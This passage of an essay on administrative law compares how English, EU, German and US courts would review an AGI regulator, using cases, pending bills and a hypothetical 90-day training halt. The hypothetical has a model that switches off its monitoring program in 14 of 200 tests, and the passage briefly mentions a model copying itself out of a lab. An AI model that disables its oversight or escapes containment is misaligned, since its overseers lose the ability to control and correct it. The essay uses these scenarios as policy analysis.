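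Strasbourg did almost the reverse, rejecting the individual claims but allowing the association's. Four women had joined the Swiss association's case as individuals, and each had to show that climate change affected her with high intensity and that she had a pressing need for personal protection. None of them did. The association could sue because it was lawfully established, existed to defend the rights of people affected, and genuinely represented them. It didn't have to show that any member could have sued alone. The judges didn't want everyone in Europe to be able to challenge general policy, but they also didn't want obvious failures to escape court review. The result is workable, though it looks odd. The Swiss courts had refused to hear any of the women's arguments, and University of Victoria's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz et al. v. Federal Department of the Environment, Transport*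 (2026) reports that this led to a second violation by Switzerland, under Article 6.

English courts let campaign groups with a sufficient interest bring an ordinary judicial review, but only a victim can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act. The EU courts are stricter still about who can sue, since a person challenging a general measure often has to be affected by it differently from everyone else.

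In the United States, a challenger must show a concrete injury that the agency helped to cause and that a court could reduce. Massachusetts met this test because it owned a lot of coastline and the sea was rising. The majority also gave weight to its status as a state, so a citizen with no coastline might well have lost. The EPA objected that American cars made too little difference to the climate, but the majority noted that US transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The four dissenters would have dismissed the case because they thought Massachusetts had not met the test.

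### How much is too little?

When a regulator does too much, a court can compare its measure with what the firm could do before, but a court reviewing inaction has no such starting point. Twelve deaths in five years may be too many, but so may four, and aiming for zero would mean banning most camping equipment.

If the heater regulator requires the label and prevents eight of every twelve deaths, it would probably win under all of these tests. Under the German test, the label is neither unsuitable nor completely inadequate, and a court would hesitate to say that preventing two thirds of the deaths falls significantly short. In Strasbourg, the regulator already has a rule and only needs to enforce it. In the United States, it must explain why it rejected a ban, and three pages on the needs of campers would probably be enough.

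Courts did better when lawmakers had already set a standard. The Strasbourg judges could compare Switzerland's emissions with Switzerland's own target, and the American justices could compare the EPA's reasons with the question the statute required it to answer. If the heater regulator's statute capped deaths from any product at one per million users each year, any of these courts could enforce the cap. But lawmakers who expect to be held to a number may choose a lenient one or none at all.

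Even without a number, a court could reverse the third step of proportionality and ask whether another measure would have protected people better with little extra burden on anyone. The cheap gas sensor would have saved all twelve people. A regulator that knows about the sensor and still settles for a label needs a good reason, and a judge can ask for it without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. A US court would reach the same result by treating the sensor as an alternative that the regulator had to consider.

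German administrative courts have another way to deal with an authority that will not act. Since a 1960 case about noise from a neighbour's band saw, they have held that an authority's freedom to stay passive shrinks as the danger grows, until only intervention is lawful. The claimant must show that the statute protects people like them. This works for a neighbour with one known source of harm, but less well for a small risk to each of a million campers.

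The European duty covers a regulator that has good rules but never enforces them, whereas *Chaney* usually prevents American courts from reviewing a failure to enforce. But the clearest European ruling against such a failure came eleven years after the explosion in Istanbul. The Strasbourg court said in the Swiss case that it can in principle examine a violation only after it has happened, and that it considers future risks only in highly exceptional circumstances.

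## Which test would better check an AGI authority?

Neither test would check everything an AGI authority might do. Proportionality, as German judges apply it, would give a company the best protection against an excessive order. Hard-look review would work better if the authority approved something dangerous, because the challenger would not have to show that the authority had interfered with a right. Lawmakers can combine the two by requiring the authority to explain in writing why a milder measure would not be enough. US lawmakers have done something similar for decisions about government suppliers.

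An AGI authority might license the training of the largest models, inspect data centres, order a company to stop, or train models itself. No such body exists yet. The European Commission has a few of these powers, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more.

### Who can stop an AI model now?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to make it safer, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not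 expressly let the Commission halt a training run.

A provider can challenge the Commission in the General Court. The judges could change the amount of a fine, as they did for Intel, but they would probably review the Commission's assessment of the danger only for manifest errors. Because the Act describes the Commission's safety measures as requests, there could be another dispute about which act a company may challenge. The Commission can still fine a provider that ignores a request.

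A bill that Germany's cabinet approved in February 2026 would make the Federal Network Agency the country's main AI supervisor. The agency would oversee uses of AI such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so German judges would seldom hear the cases most relevant to an AGI authority.

The closest thing to an AGI authority is the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. Their bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before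 releasing a model, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department's secretary would have access to companies' data centres and could change the definition of "advanced".

Congress has not passed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both houses. Democrats take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar now also wants a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI. In either case, a department under a cabinet secretary would not be an independent regulator, and after *Slaughter* Congress would struggle to create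 one.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would leave courts little to review on some of the biggest questions. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the department would have to ban AGI rather than license it. It also bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, today's models can already do this. A company could argue that its model lacked the trait, but not that a milder measure would have been enough, because Congress would already have decided that question.

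### A 90-day halt

Suppose a statute lets an authority halt any training run that poses "a serious risk of catastrophic harm". A company is halfway through training a model when the authority tests an early version. In 14 of 200 tests, the model switches off a program monitoring it. The authority's experts think the model is learning to avoid oversight. The company's experts think it was closing programs to free up memory, because its training had rewarded speed. Two respected outside groups also disagree. The authority gives the company two days to comment, then halts the run for 90 days to do more tests. The halt costs the company $300 million.

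Under Wednesbury, an English judge would ask whether any reasonable authority could have ordered this. Since one respected group shares the authority's view, the answer is almost certainly yes. The company might win by finding a plain mistake, for instance if the logs record 4 incidents instead of 14. A better expert would help little, because the judge would not choose between two respectable opinions.

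To have a British court apply the proportionality test, the company would argue that the halt interferes with its possessions by stopping it from using its own computers. The judge would decide whether the halt was proportionate but would probably give the authority a wide margin on the science, as the majority gave ministers in *Shvidler*. Preventing a catastrophe is an important aim, but whether the halt serves that aim depends on what the authority does with the time. If it has planned no further tests, the model will be as dangerous after 90 days as it was before.

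The company would then suggest training on isolated computers under closer supervision. The authority could answer with evidence it gathered after making the order. At the final balancing stage, $300 million is a heavy loss, but the company keeps its model and can resume training, so the authority would probably win.

An EU judge would check whether the test results were accurate and complete and could support the halt. The authority would win easily if it had repeated some tests with plenty of spare memory and the model had still switched off the monitor. If the authority had considered the memory explanation and found it unlikely, it would probably still win, because after *Crédit lyonnais* a judge cannot give the explanation more weight than the authority did. If it had never considered the explanation, it would probably lose.

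A German court would decide for itself what counts as a "serious risk", unless the statute gives the authority a margin of assessment, and it could appoint its own expert. But experts have no agreed way of interpreting such tests, so under the reasoning in the red kite case the court could rely on the authority's interpretation if it was plausible. The court would still have to decide how much risk the law tolerates, and the *Kalkar* ruling suggests that a small probability is enough when the possible harm is enormous. It would also examine for itself whether isolated computers would have worked as well. The authority would probably win, but the company's experts would have more influence than in the other courts.

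A US judge would check whether the authority's file covered the memory explanation, the disagreement among experts and the obvious alternatives to a halt. If it did, the authority would probably win comfortably, since courts defer most to predictions at the frontiers of science. If the authority had issued only a two-page notice, it would probably lose.

A careful authority would therefore probably win under every standard of review. That result is reasonable, because a temporary halt is a defensible response to these tests even if the company turns out to be right.

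### If the authority ignored a cheaper safeguard

Now suppose the company had offered to run the monitoring program on separate hardware that the model could not reach. This would have cost $5 million and let training continue. The authority never replied.

The company might still lose under Wednesbury. An English court requires an authority to consider a matter only if the statute says so or the matter is so obviously important that no reasonable authority would ignore it. In the EU and the United States, the company would probably win on the omission alone. But the authority could then explain why it distrusts the separate monitor and halt the run again.

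Under British or German proportionality, the authority would have to persuade the court that the monitor would not have worked as well as the halt. If the authority could not, documenting its decision better would not make a second halt lawful. A German court could ask its own expert to examine the hardware, while a British judge would rely mostly on written evidence from both sides. Proportionality is most useful in a case like this, where a judge can compare two measures without putting a value on human survival.

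Two US courts dealt with a similar requirement in 2026, although the defendant was a military department choosing its suppliers. The AI company Anthropic would not let the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which is close to the third step of the proportionality test.

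In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. The secretary of war had repeated the statutory phrase, but the record contained no discussion of milder measures. The department could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, and the company had offered to help. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The judge applied *State Farm* and found the designation arbitrary. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public.

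A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's concern. Restrictions the company builds into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as the department needed.

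The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". CCIA, a technology industry association, criticised the Washington ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), partly because of the uncertainty for contractors.

The California ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants US judges to enforce a duty to consider milder measures, even when the government invokes national security. But it may be overturned, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The company also lost under a statute with the same requirement but a broader definition of the risk. The cases are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a halt, because a government normally has more freedom to choose its own suppliers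 than to stop a company from doing business.

They are a better guide to timing. The company asked the D.C. Circuit for review on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The court expedited the case but took 200 days to decide it, so a 90-day halt would have ended long before the decision.

The company's best chance would therefore be to have the order suspended while the case continued. The California judge blocked the government after 18 days. The D.C. Circuit refused to block it in April, although it admitted that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). It compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the military's need for AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. An AGI authority would make much the same argument. In Germany,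 a lawsuit normally suspends an order automatically, but the authority can prevent this by giving written reasons why the order must take effect at once.

### If the evidence is secret

The authority may not want to publish its tests, because they might reveal how to build a weapon or teach other developers' models how to switch off a monitor.

British judges can examine such evidence in a closed hearing. A security-cleared lawyer represents the company's interests but generally cannot discuss the evidence with the company after seeing it. US judges can read classified material privately. EU judges decide whether the secrecy is justified, and disregard evidence that an authority withholds without good reason. German trial judges usually do not see withheld files. A separate panel decides whether the authority may withhold them, and an authority that does may be unable to prove its case.

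Secrecy weakens both tests. A US judge can search a secret file for gaps, but is unlikely to think of the memory explanation without the company's engineers. Under proportionality, the company has to suggest a milder measure without knowing exactly what the danger is. The German rule protects the company better, but it could force the authority to choose between revealing something dangerous and letting the training continue.

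Evidence from AI tests can be easier to check than most secret evidence because the tests can be repeated. A court cannot interview a spy's source again, but a second laboratory with security clearance could repeat the 200 tests on a copy of the model. The laboratory could tell the judge how often the model switched off the monitor without revealing how the model did it. If it found 3 incidents instead of 14, the judge would learn more from that result than from several rounds of legal argument.

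### If the authority runs the project itself

Suppose instead that the authority is training the model with public money. The model switches off its monitor in 14 of 200 tests, and the authority lets the training continue. No company objects, because none has lost anything.

A court applying the proportionality test would have no interference to examine. A campaign group could seek an ordinary judicial review in England, probably under the *Wednesbury* test, but would usually have no right to sue in the EU courts. The state's duty to protect people would probably be little help before an AI model had harmed anyone. A dangerous model, unlike the reactor at *Kalkar*, also has no obvious neighbours who could sue.

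In the United States, a challenger must show a concrete injury to get hard-look review, and a small chance of a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally may not count as one. If someone did get into court, the authority's earlier orders would be strong evidence, because the authority would have to explain why 14 incidents justified halting a private company's run but not its own. Even then, the challenge would fail if the president, whom the APA does not cover, personally approved the project.

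The better solution is to have separate agencies promote and regulate the technology. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. Some current proposals could recreate the problem. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, although the department's own laboratories also develop AI.

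Lawmakers could also decide in advance who may sue. A statute could let a public auditor or a parliamentary committee challenge the authority without showing that it had been harmed, as EU governments can with ESMA. That would be harder in the United States, where the Constitution limits who can bring a case.

### When a catastrophe outweighs everything

Extreme risks can make the last two steps of proportionality almost useless. Suppose the authority estimates that the halt removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. That saves 800,000 lives on average, so no judge would object to the $300 million. The same estimate would justify a halt of nine years. Checking whether a milder measure would suffice does not constrain the authority much either. If the separate monitor removes nine tenths of the danger, the remaining tenth still means 80,000 deaths on average, and the authority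 can say that the monitor falls well short of a halt.

But this calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the average falls from 800,000 deaths to 800. A judge can ask what in the test results supports one number over the other, and the *Pfizer* ruling prevents EU authorities from acting on a purely hypothetical risk. The judge can also ask whether stopping a careful company could let a careless one overtake it, or leave the authority with the only powerful model. These questions concern evidence and reasoning, so when the stakes are this high, a proportionality court reviews the decision in much the same way as a hard-look court.

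Judges also tend to defer more as the stakes rise, so an authority's most drastic orders could get the least scrutiny. It makes sense to let the authority act early on weak evidence, because waiting for proof could be fatal, but that reason weakens with time. After 90 days the authority should know more, and a court could reasonably expect better evidence for each extension, much as German judges expected more of the ECB the longer it bought bonds.

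An advantage of hard-look review is that the authority must put its reasons on record before anyone knows who will sue. Other experts can then dispute those reasons, and the next administration cannot easily pretend that the danger was never discussed. The test's main weakness is that an authority too attached to its halt could discuss the separate monitor at length, reject it on doubtful grounds and still win in court.

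Delay is easier to manage. If a model might copy itself out of the laboratory tonight, the authority cannot spend a month writing an analysis, but a statute could let it act first and give full reasons within a week. AI may also change the value of the written record. Agencies used to spend years producing thousands of pages, which was wasteful but made officials study the subject. An AI system can now draft such a document very quickly, and a company can produce thousands of objections just as fast. Judges would do better to examine the test data, and whether anyone outside the authority had checked it, than to give weight to a report's length.

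### Putting the limits in the statute

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) already combines parts of both approaches. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, up to shutting a model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version.

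A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The secretary would have to report the order to Congress.

This is a reasonable start, and the word "proportionate" would give judges something to enforce. But the bill sets no time limit on orders and does not require the secretary to explain why milder steps would not be enough. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the secretary could not halt the imaginary training run, where the only evidence comes from tests. This would protect companies from orders based on disputed experiments, but the government would have to wait until a model had, for example, killed ten people or evaded its monitors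 in real use, which may be too late for the most dangerous models.

Conditions like those on ESMA's short-selling power could fill some of these gaps. A halt could lapse after 30 days unless the authority renewed it with new evidence. The authority should also have to discuss the milder measures it considered, not merely declare that none would work. The statute in the California case required such a discussion in the notices to Congress. The secretary of war sent six identical notices without one, which made it much easier for the judge to see that the department had not properly considered milder measures.

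Expiry dates can also help an authority avoid review, because it could issue a series of short orders that each expire before a court rules on them. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to set a deadline for rulings and let judges rule on expired orders. A specialist tribunal like the one in *Tesco* could probably work faster than an ordinary court, because its members would already know what an AI evaluation is. It could also repeat the disputed tests.

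Lawmakers could go further and provide a merits appeal, which would let the tribunal replace the halt with the separate monitor. That would suit the case of the cheaper safeguard well. But it would also make the tribunal the real AGI authority whenever a company appealed, and it's not obvious that three tribunal members should decide how much risk everyone else must accept. It would be safer to let the tribunal replace a halt only if it found that a milder measure would protect people equally well, and to keep the halt in force until it decided.

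The same rules should apply when the authority approves a project, including its own. It would have to publish its reasons and explain why it had rejected stricter safeguards, and a public body outside its control would need the right to challenge those reasons. Otherwise the authority would have to justify every order to stop training, but could let a dangerous run continue without explaining why.
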